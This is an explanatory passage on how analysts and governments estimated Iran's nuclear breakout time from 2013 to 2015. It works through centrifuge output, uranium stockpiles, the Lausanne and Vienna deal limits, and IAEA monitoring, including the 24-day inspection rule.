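Analysts outside Iran had to infer a centrifuge's output from the IAEA's figures for production and for the number of machines running. At its best rate, Natanz produced about 7.9 kg of 3.5 percent enriched uranium hexafluoride a day, or some 1,960 kg of uranium a year. The SWU equation converts this to about 0.79 SWU per machine per year if the tails contained 0.4 percent uranium-235, and about 0.94 if they contained 0.3 percent. The Wisconsin Project's figure was 0.79, while the physicist R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used 0.9 in *Kemp: Setting a Goal for Iran Talks*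 (2013). Careful analysts could therefore disagree by about 15 percent on the output per machine, even with the same production data.

Inspectors counted the centrifuges running on the day of a visit. The Wisconsin Project pointed out that Iran might run more centrifuges when inspectors were away, or deliberately run its centrifuges below capacity.

The dispute was sharper in 2009, when Fordow came to light and Iran had less of a production record. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* drew many emails challenging its numbers, some of them rude. In response, the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* introduced the published calculation behind those numbers and argued that there was little evidence for the commonly quoted output of an Iranian centrifuge. The output mattered because people were trying to infer the plant's purpose from its size. At 0.8 SWU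 per machine, 3,000 IR-1s deliver 2,400 SWU a year. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr needs about 100,000 SWU for a year's fuel, so Fordow would have taken some forty years to produce that much. Starting with LEU from Natanz, the same plant could have produced a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in about ten months. A lower output per machine would have made Fordow less useful for a bomb, and even less useful for fueling a power station.

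The IR-2m was harder still to rate, because Iran had never run it in the main plant. Kemp assumed 5 SWU a year per machine and allowed a little for losses in the cascade. On that basis, the roughly one thousand IR-2ms at Natanz had a potential capacity of 4,900 SWU a year, more than half that of all the IR-1s running there. He concluded that negotiators should limit total separative capacity rather than the number of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank led by the physicist David Albright, used a range of 3 to 5 SWU per machine in 2013. It later settled on about 3.6, after the IAEA reported data from a working cascade.

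#### Machines standing idle

In 2013 Iran had about 9,000 IR-1s that were installed but not enriching uranium. Including them in an estimate of breakout time cuts it by about half. Heinonen's estimate was six or seven months without them and three months with them if Iran started with natural uranium. If it started with LEU, the estimate was three months without them and four to six weeks with them. He thought that adding the 1,000 IR-2ms would shorten these times by another third, though by his own ratings of the machines the reduction should be nearer a quarter.

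A breakout estimate can reasonably include or exclude idle centrifuges, depending on how long the breakout would take. A newly started cascade has to run for a while before operators can withdraw any product, so machines that were idle at the start would add little in the first weeks. For a six-month breakout, it would be strange to assume that Iran would leave half its centrifuges switched off.

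#### Real cascades and the time to rearrange them

The SWU equation describes an ideal cascade, in which streams of different enrichment never mix. Mixing them undoes some of the separation. Iran's cascades fell well short of this ideal, and most were arranged to make LEU, so they would work less well with a different feed or product. Centrifuges would also break. Kemp left out these losses and the time needed to adjust the cascades because he wanted the most efficient case that was still credible.

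Over several years, Albright's institute worked with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia who simulated breakout with cascades like those Iran actually had. Albright and Burkhard explain in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that the simulations followed a route developed in Pakistan, which enriches natural uranium to weapons grade in four steps, to 3.5, 20, 60 and 90 percent. A state that already has enough low-enriched uranium can skip the first step. The simulations showed that the ideal equation seriously underestimated the time a small and not very advanced program would need.

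The institute's October 2013 estimate shows roughly how large the correction is. The Jewish Press' *Iran Weeks Away from Nuke* (2013) reports the institute's finding that Iran could produce a significant quantity in as little as 1.0 to 1.6 months, using all its installed centrifuges and all its nearly 20 percent hexafluoride. Set-up took two weeks of that, leaving two to five weeks of enrichment. The bare equation gives less than two weeks for Iran's 18,458 IR-1s, at 0.8 SWU each, to do the 510 SWU in the table, even without the IR-2ms. The difference comes partly from the stock, which was barely large enough, and the rest from the cascades.

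### An Iranian estimate of 18 months

Officials in Tehran disliked the whole exercise, and during the nuclear talks an Iranian website with apparent government backing, nuclearenergy.ir, published a calculation of its own. It concluded that Iran would need at least 18 months to produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, kept the site's figure for the output of 9,000 IR-1s, 6,860 to 10,800 SWU a year, and changed the other assumptions one at a time:

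- With the site's requirement of 10,000 SWU for one weapon, enrichment takes 12 to 18 months.
- With 6,000 SWU, the site's own figure before it added an allowance for losses, it takes 6.7 to 10.5 months.
- With LEU as the feed instead of natural uranium, it takes 2.2 to 3.5 months.
- With all the installed IR-1s instead of half of them, it takes 1.1 to 1.8 months.
- With some weeks added for rearranging the cascades, the total is roughly 2 to 3 months.

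The site had assumed that rearranging the cascades would take at least six months. Albright and Stricker replied that Iranian nuclear officials had talked about reconnecting them in about a day.

The site argued that a country making its first bomb would waste material while it learned, so it raised the uranium requirement by two thirds. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies answered that the 25 kg already covers such losses, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran Fact File*. Albright and Stricker added that the low output per machine already reflected the inefficiency of the cascades, so the site had counted that inefficiency twice. The site was right that beginners waste uranium, but the Wisconsin Project thought a 20 percent loss was reasonable, which is a smaller allowance than the site's.

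The assumption that Iran would start from natural uranium is much harder to defend, because Iran had tonnes of LEU in the form of hexafluoride and a government in a hurry would use it. Starting from LEU instead cuts the estimate to about a third, proportionally the largest reduction on the list.

### One weapon or five

All these estimates cover only the first weapon, and the Wisconsin Project doubted that one was the right number to use. In its later timetables, it assumed that Iran would want five, Iran's goal when it began work on nuclear weapons. A country with a single bomb would have to test it to be sure that it worked. It would then have none left to deter its rivals, who would probably detect the dash and retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, likewise calls a dash for one weapon highly improbable. Kemp disagreed and thought that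 even one bomb was significant.

How much longer it takes to make several weapons than one depends heavily on the LEU stockpile. The Wisconsin Project estimated that Iran had enough LEU for about seven weapons in the autumn of 2015, just before it began shipping the material out. Five weapons would have required 5 × 955 SWU, or about eight months with 9,000 IR-1s, compared with 1.6 months for one. In early 2020, Iran had enough LEU for only one weapon and was using 6,104 IR-1s. The Wisconsin Project then estimated at least 2.3 months for the first weapon but 3.5 years for five, because the other four would have to start from natural uranium. A country with a breakout time of two months may therefore be months or years away from a small arsenal.

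The enrichment level of the starting stock matters just as much. In the 2020 calculation, enriching enough uranium for five weapons took about 4,700 SWU starting from LEU. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, a later version, gives a figure of only 480 SWU for a stock already enriched to 60 percent.

### What the estimators assumed

The estimators also wanted the number to represent different things. Albright and Burkhard describe theirs as a realistic minimum, or a "credible worst-case estimate". They allow for breakage and inefficiency but not for the accidents and delays that had often held Iran back, because a program that has done badly can improve. The institute usually published a range. In October 2012 its figure was at least two to four months, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Enrichment Pace*. A year later the figure had fallen to 1.0 to 1.6 months, because Iran had new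 centrifuges and a larger stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. Heinonen did simple arithmetic with round numbers, which anyone could check.

The US government had the best information but published the least about its method. In *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*, Moniz (2015), then US energy secretary, named nine laboratories and other sites that had supported the American negotiators, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Oak Ridge. He put the breakout time before the deal at two to three months. The government could also test its assumptions on real centrifuges. *In U.S. Labs, a Race to Stop Iran* (Sanger and Broad, 2015) reported that the government had built a secret replica of Iranian nuclear facilities at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States had a cascade of IR-1s for checking its estimates.

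| Estimator | 90 percent uranium for one weapon | Output per IR-1, SWU a year | Centrifuges | Breakout time from Iran's enriched stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Science and International Security, October 2013, in The Jewish Press | One significant quantity | Derived from operating data and simulations | All installed | 1.0 to 1.6 months, using the 20 percent stock |
| Heinonen, for the Washington Institute | 27 kg | 1 | 9,000 IR-1s, or 18,000 | 3 months, or 4 to 6 weeks |
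| Wisconsin Project, autumn 2015 | 20 kg, including losses | 0.79 | 9,000 IR-1s | 1.6 months |
| US government, in Moniz | Not given | Not given | Not given | 2 to 3 months |

Secretary of State John Kerry publicly gave a figure of about two months. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) attributed it to a calculation based on Iran's installed and running centrifuges and its stock of uranium below 5 percent. The equation gives a similar result. At 0.8 SWU each, Iran's 18,458 IR-1s would need 1.6 months to do the 2,000 SWU of work required to get from 3.5 percent uranium to a significant quantity, and two weeks of set-up bring the total to about two months. This estimate leaves out the IR-2ms and the 20 percent stock, which would shorten the time, and all the losses in real cascades, which would lengthen it.

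## 2013 to 2015: negotiating for a one-year breakout time

### The interim deal

On 24 November 2013, Iran and the P5+1 agreed on an interim deal in Geneva, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013). It took effect in January 2014 and was to last six months, but the parties extended it while they negotiated a final deal.

Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent. It would dilute part of its uranium hexafluoride enriched to nearly 20 percent, bringing it to 5 percent or less, and convert the rest to oxide for reactor fuel. It would not install more centrifuges, feed uranium into idle ones, or add parts to the reactor at Arak. The centrifuges already running could keep making LEU, but Iran was to convert the new material to oxide once it had a plant for this. Inspectors gained daily access to surveillance records at Natanz and Fordow and could visit the workshops where Iran built centrifuges.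 In return, Iran received some relief from sanctions, including access to $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue.

The 20 percent material was the most urgent problem, because Iran had already done most of the enrichment work on it. Dilution undid much of that work, while conversion to oxide put the uranium in a form that centrifuges cannot use without undoing the enrichment. Iran also promised not to build a line for converting the oxide back. David Albright's institute had estimated a breakout time of 1.0 to 1.6 months with the 20 percent hexafluoride. Without it, breakout would take about two months, according to his Senate testimony, *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal* (Albright, 2014). He warned that conversion to oxide was only a delay, because Iran still had enough oxide for one weapon and could convert it back within months.

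Robert Einhorn, a State Department adviser on nonproliferation until June 2013, estimated a larger gain. In *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (Brookings, 2014), he wrote that these steps would lengthen breakout time by "roughly a few months". That is hard to reconcile with his estimate that breakout time would still be only two to three months under the interim deal. The freeze probably mattered more than the gain, since it kept Iran from shortening breakout time further during the talks.

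### From six months to a year

Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 8 April 2014 that Iran's breakout time was about two months. A newspaper had just reported that the administration might aim for six to twelve months. Kerry would not say what he would settle for, but said that even six to twelve months would be "significantly more" than two, according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2014). The committee's chairman, Robert Menendez, replied that Congress had not built up the sanctions on Iran to gain six or twelve months.

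The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* (2015) traces the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had left his post as President Barack Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction a year earlier. Samore predicted that the White House would accept a deal that guaranteed a year's notice. By October 2014 Kerry was promising "a minimum of a year". In January 2015 Deputy Secretary of State Antony Blinken told senators that the administration's "entire focus" was on keeping Iran at least a year away from a bomb's worth of material. A few weeks later the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called a one-year minimum the "key red line" of the P5+1.

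The negotiators' private goal may have changed less than their public one. A former US nuclear security official recalled in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* that they had guidance to seek a one-year breakout time and maintain it for a decade or more. If they already had that guidance in April 2014, Kerry was being vague to leave room to bargain.

### Why a year?

The argument for a long breakout time was that other governments would need time to respond if Iran began a dash for a bomb. Someone would first have to notice, perhaps because inspectors were locked out of a plant or saw technicians reconnecting cascades for higher enrichment. If the evidence was ambiguous, the IAEA and intelligence agencies would have to confirm what Iran was doing, and Einhorn expected Iran to stall them for as long as it could. Diplomats would press Iran privately to stop. The IAEA's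 board would meet and perhaps refer the matter to the Security Council, which would debate what to do, while the United States and its allies prepared sanctions of their own. If all this failed, they could bomb the plants.

Einhorn thought the steps short of force could take many months, and governments would need to try them first if they wanted other countries to accept an attack as legitimate. But he did not say how long each step would take, and he wrote that there was no definite answer to how long the breakout time should be. A shorter time could deter Iran just as well if inspectors were likely to catch a violation early and Iran believed the punishment would be severe. He concluded that the choice would come down to "a political judgment".

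Albright called the same idea "reaction time". He left out the time needed for weaponization because weaponization is so hard to detect that other governments could not count on having that time to react. He thought six months would be adequate under certain conditions, though US negotiators typically sought twelve.

Sanctions were the weakest step in the sequence. Menendez said every round of sanctions had needed at least six months to become enforceable, and longer to enforce. Kerry more or less conceded this, answering that sanctions would not "make the difference" once Iran was openly breaking out, and that the United States would probably respond immediately. The Wisconsin Project concluded that a one-year deal would depend on the threat of force, whether or not the deal's supporters admitted it. It cited the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought it "illusory" to expect new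 sanctions to change a decision to build a bomb within a year. Samore had originally argued for a year on explicitly military grounds, saying it gave "more than enough time to destroy the facility".

A year was therefore more than the United States needed for an air strike and probably less than it needed for sanctions to work. The additional months would still allow time to check the evidence, win over allies and give Iran's leaders a chance to back down. These benefits justify a breakout time well above two months, but none of these writers used them to derive twelve months rather than nine or fifteen.

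The rest of the explanation is political. Kerry acknowledged that any deal would have to "pass muster with Congress", where 83 senators had signed a letter demanding that a deal dismantle Iran's nuclear weapons program. The administration did not believe Iran would ever agree to give up enrichment, so it needed another way to show that a deal was worth having. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expected the increase in breakout time from two months to a year to be the "big selling point". Samore thought it implausible that Iran would rush to build a single bomb. But in Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014), he told the journalist Gareth Porter it was "a political fact of life" that breakout time would be the test of any deal, because there was no other way to measure one.

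### Iran's "practical needs"

Iran did not accept breakout time as a standard. In June 2014 its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, posted an eight-page Iranian report online and urged negotiators to examine "the myth of breakout" (Al-Monitor, 2014). A senior Iranian official told the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, that a weapon would take years to build and that no state had ever invited a military strike just to make a few kilograms of HEU.

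Zarif also had an alternative. According to Common Dreams' *Iran Reveals Proposal Ensuring Against Nuclear Breakout* (2014), when he was ambassador to the UN in 2005, he asked American nuclear scientists what would reassure the West, then drafted a proposal to turn all of Iran's enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately. Iran would have kept its centrifuges but had almost no enriched uranium to feed into them.

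In the talks, Iran relied mainly on a phrase in the interim deal, in which both sides had agreed that the final deal would allow an enrichment program "consistent with practical needs". Iran took this to mean enough enrichment to fuel its power reactor at Bushehr. In July 2014 the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that the other side wanted Iran to accept 10,000 SWU a year but that the country needed 190,000. He added that it might not need that much for five years, according to the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI. The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014) reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said this capacity would secure fuel for Bushehr, Arak and the research reactor in Tehran after the Russian supply contract ended.

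A week later nuclearenergy.ir, the website behind the 18-month breakout estimate, published a report on how much enrichment Iran's reactors needed. The report, summarized by The Iran Primer, put the requirement at 190,738 SWU a year for Bushehr and 830 for the Tehran reactor. Iran's total capacity, including idle machines, was then about 22,000. According to the report, Iran would not need the full amount until the contract with Russia expired in 2021. But the report also gave reasons for not relying on foreign suppliers. Iran owned 10 percent of Eurodif, a European enrichment company, and had never received its share of the output. In 2009 Iran could not obtain fuel for the Tehran reactor, so it made its own.

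Outside experts doubted Khamenei's figure of 190,000 SWU. Mark Hibbs, a specialist on nuclear programs, put Bushehr's needs at about 100,000 SWU a year. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) noted that Khamenei's figure was too high for Bushehr alone and much too low for the five to twenty reactors that Iranian officials talked about building. It suggested that he might have chosen a figure he expected to bargain down. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment* similarly dismissed as an opening position a claim that each power reactor would require 100,000 IR-1s.

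However many centrifuges Iran had, enriched uranium from Natanz would not give it a secure fuel supply for Bushehr without Russian cooperation, because a Russian company, TVEL, made the reactor's fuel assemblies (Hibbs 2014). According to the Iranian report, Iran could address this by making slight changes to the fuel design and testing the result in the Tehran reactor. Einhorn thought it simpler for Iran to store several loads of finished Russian fuel. He added that Iran had little reason to distrust Russia as a supplier, since Russia had built and fueled Bushehr despite international opposition.

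Iran's experience with suppliers justified some caution. But fueling a power reactor takes far more enrichment than making a bomb, so Iran's demand was incompatible with a one-year breakout time. In four days, a plant delivering 190,000 SWU a year could do the 2,000 SWU needed to turn LEU into enough material for one weapon. Starting from natural uranium, it would take less than two weeks, or about three weeks at Hibbs's lower figure for Bushehr.

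According to Einhorn, Iran could not build its own power reactor for 15 to 20 years, and until then it needed domestically made fuel only for research reactors. He estimated that a redesigned reactor at Arak would need the output of 650 to 1,300 IR-1 centrifuges if it ran on 5 percent fuel. A few thousand centrifuges would therefore meet Iran's needs under an agreement of limited duration. Iran wanted the agreement to last about five years and the United States wanted about twenty. They eventually compromised on a set of limits that expired at different times.

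### Trading centrifuges for uranium

Setting the target in months gave the negotiators some freedom, because many combinations of centrifuges and enriched uranium produce the same breakout time. The former official in Defense One compared the variables to sliders. If one side insisted on more centrifuges, the other could ask for a smaller stock of enriched uranium to keep the breakout time the same.

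Einhorn quotes two packages that illustrate this, both from simulations that Albright's institute ran with the University of Virginia. In both, the uranium is hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent, and Iran has no 20 percent material to use. The figures in the middle columns come from the separative work equation, assuming each machine produces 0.8 SWU a year.

| IR-1 centrifuges | LEU stock | Work for one weapon | Capacity per year | Time in an ideal cascade | Time in the simulations |
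|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 500 kg | about 3,900 SWU | 4,800 SWU | 10 months | 12 months |
| 2,000 | 1,500 kg | about 1,300 SWU | 1,600 SWU | 10 months | 12 to 14 months |

The first package has three times as many centrifuges as the second but also requires three times as much enrichment work. Its 500 kg of LEU is less than half what a weapon requires, so the plant would have to make the rest from natural uranium. In the second package, Iran has more LEU than it needs, so it can leave about 1 percent uranium-235 in the tails. The simulated times are longer because they include set-up time and losses in real cascades.

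Trading a smaller stock for more centrifuges works only when the stock is already small. About 1,000 to 1,200 kg of this hexafluoride is enough for a weapon, so a limit above that level would hardly affect the time needed to make the first weapon. Einhorn expected Iran to have about 7,600 kg in the summer of 2014. Iran would have had to give up more than six tonnes before further reductions allowed it any more centrifuges.

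Some proposals would have left Iran with 7,000, 8,000 or more IR-1s and almost no LEU. Albright objected that the machines would keep making the LEU that Iran was supposed to get rid of. He calculated that with 10,000 IR-1s and a 500 kg limit on LEU, the breakout time would be six months, assuming Iran could also recover 50 kg of nearly 20 percent enriched hexafluoride from its oxide. But the plant would produce almost 250 kg of LEU a month. If Iran reported a problem with shipping or conversion, it would have 1,000 kg after two months and a breakout time of about four months, without appearing to have made a dash. Albright therefore wanted no more than 4,000 to 5,000 IR-1s, with a small stock as an additional safeguard.

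The same concern led Western negotiators to reject an Iranian offer to keep all the centrifuges but run them more slowly and feed them less uranium. Output might have fallen by a third, but Iran could have restored it in a day. Removing centrifuges would take longer to reverse, but it would not be permanent. Albright's institute had looked for ways to disable the plants without destroying equipment and found that Iran could reverse each of them in less than six months.

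### Moniz, Salehi and the Lausanne framework

By early 2015 many of the remaining disputes were about engineering, and both governments sent their most senior nuclear officials. Salehi joined the Iranian team in February, and Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, came to negotiate with him. Moniz was a physicist who had taught for decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Salehi had earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering in the 1970s. They worked on centrifuges, stockpiles, research and the Arak reactor, while Kerry and Zarif dealt with sanctions and the political terms.

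Moniz could also call on the US national laboratories. When the negotiators considered a new combination of limits on centrifuges, uranium and research, specialists there could calculate the resulting breakout time. This made it practical to bargain over several limits at once.

On 2 April 2015, in Lausanne, Switzerland, the parties announced the framework of a final deal. *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal* (Lewis, 2015) reports that Iran would keep 6,104 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges, all of them IR-1s. Of these, 5,060 would enrich uranium at Natanz, to no more than 3.67 percent. The other 1,044 would stay at Fordow, where Iran would stop enriching uranium and use some of the machines to separate isotopes of other elements for medicine and industry. Iran would store the centrifuges it gave up under IAEA seal and cut its stock of LEU to 300 kg. These terms resemble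 the first package in the table, but with fewer machines and less uranium.

Lewis compared this with what might happen if the talks failed. Iran planned to install about 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz, including advanced models, and he estimated that breakout would then take a few days. This was a worst case, and not an immediate one, because Iran had needed nearly seven years to install its first 19,000 centrifuges.

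The parties issued only a short joint statement at Lausanne, so most reporting relied on a much longer American summary. Porter, writing in Common Dreams, found that the summary left important points open. It said that Iran's research on advanced centrifuges must be consistent with a breakout time of at least a year for the first ten years, but did not specify what research that would allow. The two sides also described the lifting of sanctions differently. Kerry spoke of relief "in phases", while Zarif quoted the joint statement's promise to end all nuclear-related secondary sanctions and asked on Twitter, "Is this gradual?"

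### Demands for more than a year

Critics had been arguing for months that a year was too little. In December 2014 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) recorded Menendez's doubts that a year would be enough if most of Iran's plants stayed in place and the sanctions were gone. He said the only option left by then would probably be military. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, an article republished by Derasat, former CIA director Michael Hayden, Olli Heinonen and former State Department official Ray Takeyh pointed out that American officials would have to validate any sign of cheating before they could act on it, which would use up part of the year. Some people in Washington wanted eighteen months or two years. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted Iran to have no centrifuges, and told Congress in March 2015 that Israel estimated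 the breakout time would be shorter than a year.

Crisis Group replied that the United States could strike Iran's plants at any point, so there was "little practical difference" between breakout times of six, 12 and 24 months. This argument is persuasive if force is the only response that matters, but less so for anyone who hopes to settle the crisis without it. Einhorn replied to those who wanted no enrichment at all that even complete dismantlement would only buy time, because Iran would keep its knowledge and could rebuild.

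A longer target would also have required much deeper cuts. By the separative work equation, a two-year breakout time would have limited Iran to about 3,400 IR-1s, even if it had no LEU. A working enrichment plant always has some LEU, because that is what it produces, so the real limit would have been lower unless losses in the cascades offset the effect of that LEU. Meanwhile, Iran's leaders were publicly refusing to dismantle any centrifuges.

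Other critics thought the limits would not achieve even the promised one-year breakout time. In June 2015 Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas wrote in *The New York Times* that the breakout time under the deal would be about three months. The Belfer Center's *Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* gave the article its "prize of the week" for confusing the public debate.

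## 2015 to 2018: how the deal's limits produced a year

The final deal, announced in Vienna on 14 July 2015, kept the numbers from Lausanne and filled in many of the missing details. It restricted the size and enrichment level of Iran's uranium stock and the number and efficiency of its centrifuges. These are the four factors that determine breakout time, according to JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank critical of the deal.

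### The limits and how long they lasted

*Annex I* of the deal, which the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS) published, sets out the exact terms. The periods in the table run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016. On that day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required cuts, and the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1s enriching uranium at Natanz, in their existing cascades | 10 years |
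| Uranium tests only on the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 among advanced centrifuges, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years, with larger tests after 8.5 |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| No more than 300 kg of hexafluoride at up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| No enrichment or nuclear material at Fordow, and no more than 1,044 IR-1s there | 15 years |
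| No reprocessing of spent fuel and no new heavy-water reactors | 15 years |
| Export of all spent fuel from the redesigned Arak reactor | The reactor's lifetime |

Iran had to give up 98 percent of its enriched uranium, according to Samore. It could dilute the uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium.

The research limits were meant to stop Iran from replacing the IR-1 with a much faster centrifuge. Iran could test a few advanced machines with uranium, but it had to weld the pipes of its IR-6 and IR-8 cascades so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together. In the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, written after Lausanne, Olli Heinonen and Simon Henderson calculated that the research area at Natanz could deliver 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, enough to reduce the breakout time to eight months if Iran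 kept it as it was. The final deal removed that problem by requiring Iran to dismantle two test cascades of 164 machines each, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s.

Iran agreed to fill the openings of the Arak reactor's core vessel with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a new design, with half the power and fuel made of low-enriched instead of natural uranium. Samore estimates that this would cut its plutonium output from 6–8 kilograms a year to just over one, so producing enough for a bomb would take several years. Changing the reactor back would take 1.5 to 2.5 years and be highly visible.

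### Rebuilding the one-year figure

The US government did not publish its calculation, but the separative work equation comes close to the same answer. Suppose Iran starts with the full 300 kg of hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent. With tails of 0.3 percent, the feed needed for each kilogram of 90 percent uranium is:

F/P = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0367 − 0.003) ≈ 26.6 kg

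The stock therefore yields 203 / 26.6, or about 7.6 kg. At 69 SWU per kilogram, that takes about 525 SWU. A significant quantity is 27.8 kg at this enrichment level, so Iran still has to make 20.2 kg from natural uranium, at 193 SWU per kilogram:

525 + (20.2 × 193) ≈ 4,400 SWU

If each IR-1 delivers 0.8 SWU a year, 5,060 of them deliver 4,048 SWU a year and breakout takes 13.1 months. At 0.9 SWU each, they deliver 4,554 SWU a year and breakout takes 11.6 months.

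The deal had to cut both centrifuges and uranium to produce a one-year breakout time. If Iran had kept several tonnes of LEU, the same 5,060 centrifuges could have produced a significant quantity in less than six months, because enriching from LEU would have taken only 2,000 SWU. If it had kept all 18,458 of its IR-1s but only 300 kg of LEU, breakout would have taken about three and a half months.

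This calculation assumes an ideal cascade and leaves out set-up time, so the real time would probably have been longer. According to Samore, the government's estimate used the IR-1's observed performance and the existing cascade layout.

The Wisconsin Project also estimated a year, but partly by coincidence. It assumed that a weapon needed less material, which would take about 4,000 SWU to enrich from natural uranium, and it ignored the 300 kg stock. At 0.79 SWU per machine per year, 5,060 IR-1s would do that work in 12 months. Counting the stock would have shortened the estimate to about nine months.

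### Why critics reached shorter times

The next table starts from the same calculation, with an output of 0.85 SWU per machine, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.3 months |
| Output of 0.66 SWU per machine | 15.8 months |
| Tails of 0.4 percent instead of 0.3 | 11.0 months |
| 25 kg of 90 percent uranium instead of 27.8 kg | 10.8 months |
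| The 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow also enrich uranium | 10.2 months |
| LEU stock of 600 kg instead of 300 kg | 9.7 months |
| 20 kg of 90 percent uranium, as the Wisconsin Project assumed | 8.1 months |
| Output of 1.3 SWU per machine | 8.1 months |
| 1,008 stored IR-2ms reinstalled, at 3.7 SWU each | 6.6 months |

The outputs of 0.66 and 1.3 SWU both came from Iran. Heinonen and Henderson report that Tehran used 0.66 for its own calculations, while Washington used 0.9 to 1.0. The figure of 1.3 comes from a remark by Ali Akbar Salehi in August 2014 that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. Heinonen and Henderson assumed that he was counting the weight of hexafluoride, converted the figure to 1.3 SWU for uranium alone, and concluded that the breakout time might be seven or eight months. But "less than 2" is an upper bound, and production at Natanz had never indicated an average much above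 0.9. Their call for a limit on total capacity, which Kemp had also made in 2013, was better founded. They set the limit at 5,000 SWU a year. The deal partly met this request by requiring an agreed procedure for measuring the IR-1's performance, so that a significant improvement would count as exceeding the limit.

The LEU stock was hard to keep within its limit. In his Senate testimony that August, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) estimated that 5,000 IR-1s would make about 100 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month. Iran would therefore have to export or dilute that amount, a third of its permitted stock, every month or stop enriching. By the equation, each extra 100 kg would shorten the breakout time by nearly a month. The deal also allowed exemptions for LEU in certain kinds of fuel, and Albright wanted the United States to refuse nearly all of them.

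Reinstalling the IR-2ms makes the largest difference, because the deal let Iran store them at Natanz instead of destroying them. The table's figure of 6.6 months applies if they all start work on the first day. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security put the figure at seven months and considered reinstallation likely in a breakout (*Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan*, 2016). The official figure of a year left out reinstallation, which was a real weakness, although Iran could not have taken the machines out of monitored storage without alerting the inspectors.

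Several of these changes could also occur together. If Iran reinstalled its IR-2ms and IR-1 output were 1.3 SWU, breakout time would fall to about five months. But Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium, and Samore points out that its leaders could not count on avoiding unexpected technical problems.

### What monitoring added

A year of breakout time is useful only if other governments learn of the dash near the beginning. If they learn of it after ten months, they have two months left. At the declared plants, the deal gave inspectors several ways to notice early:

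- **Enrichment:** inspectors could visit Natanz daily for 15 years, and instruments on the pipes measured the enrichment level continuously.
- **Stored centrifuges:** the IAEA monitored them continuously for 15 years, with electronic seals that reported tampering to inspectors at the site.
- **New centrifuges:** for 20 years, Iran had to account for every rotor tube and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge.
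- **Uranium supply:** for 25 years, the IAEA could track uranium concentrate from Iran's ore-processing plants to the plant that turned it into hexafluoride.

In a fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Heinonen divided breakout time into detection time and action time. He allowed two weeks for detecting an open violation. The IAEA would then confirm its findings with Iran, and its board would need another one or two weeks to act. That would leave about eleven months of a one-year breakout time, though he warned that administrative delays and attempts to settle the matter could easily use up several of those months.

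Inspectors tracked rotors and uranium concentrate mainly to guard against sneak-out. If they account for all the material at each stage, a state that wants a secret bomb has to build a whole secret supply chain. Samore thought such an effort very unlikely to succeed as long as intelligence agencies kept watching, and noted that Western agencies had found both Natanz and Fordow before Iran installed any centrifuges there. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. For ten years, Iran could import sensitive nuclear goods only through a channel in which any participant in the deal could block a purchase.

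#### The 24-day rule

If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared site, including a military one, it would first ask Iran for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy it, the agency could request access, and a timetable would begin:

1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to settle the question.
2. If they failed, the Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the P5+1 and the EU, had 7 days to decide what Iran must do. Five of the eight votes were enough, so the United States and its European partners could outvote Iran, Russia and China.
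3. Iran had 3 days to comply.

Critics had wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Additional Protocol already provided for access at 24 hours' notice, but set no deadline for resolving a refusal. According to Albright, the deal's 24-day deadline was a compromise between the three months Iran wanted and the few days at most that the other side considered reasonable. He thought this was enough time for Iran to hide explosives tests, a small centrifuge workshop, or an enrichment plant with up to a few hundred advanced machines, but that it could not easily hide a plant with thousands of centrifuges or a large uranium conversion plant.

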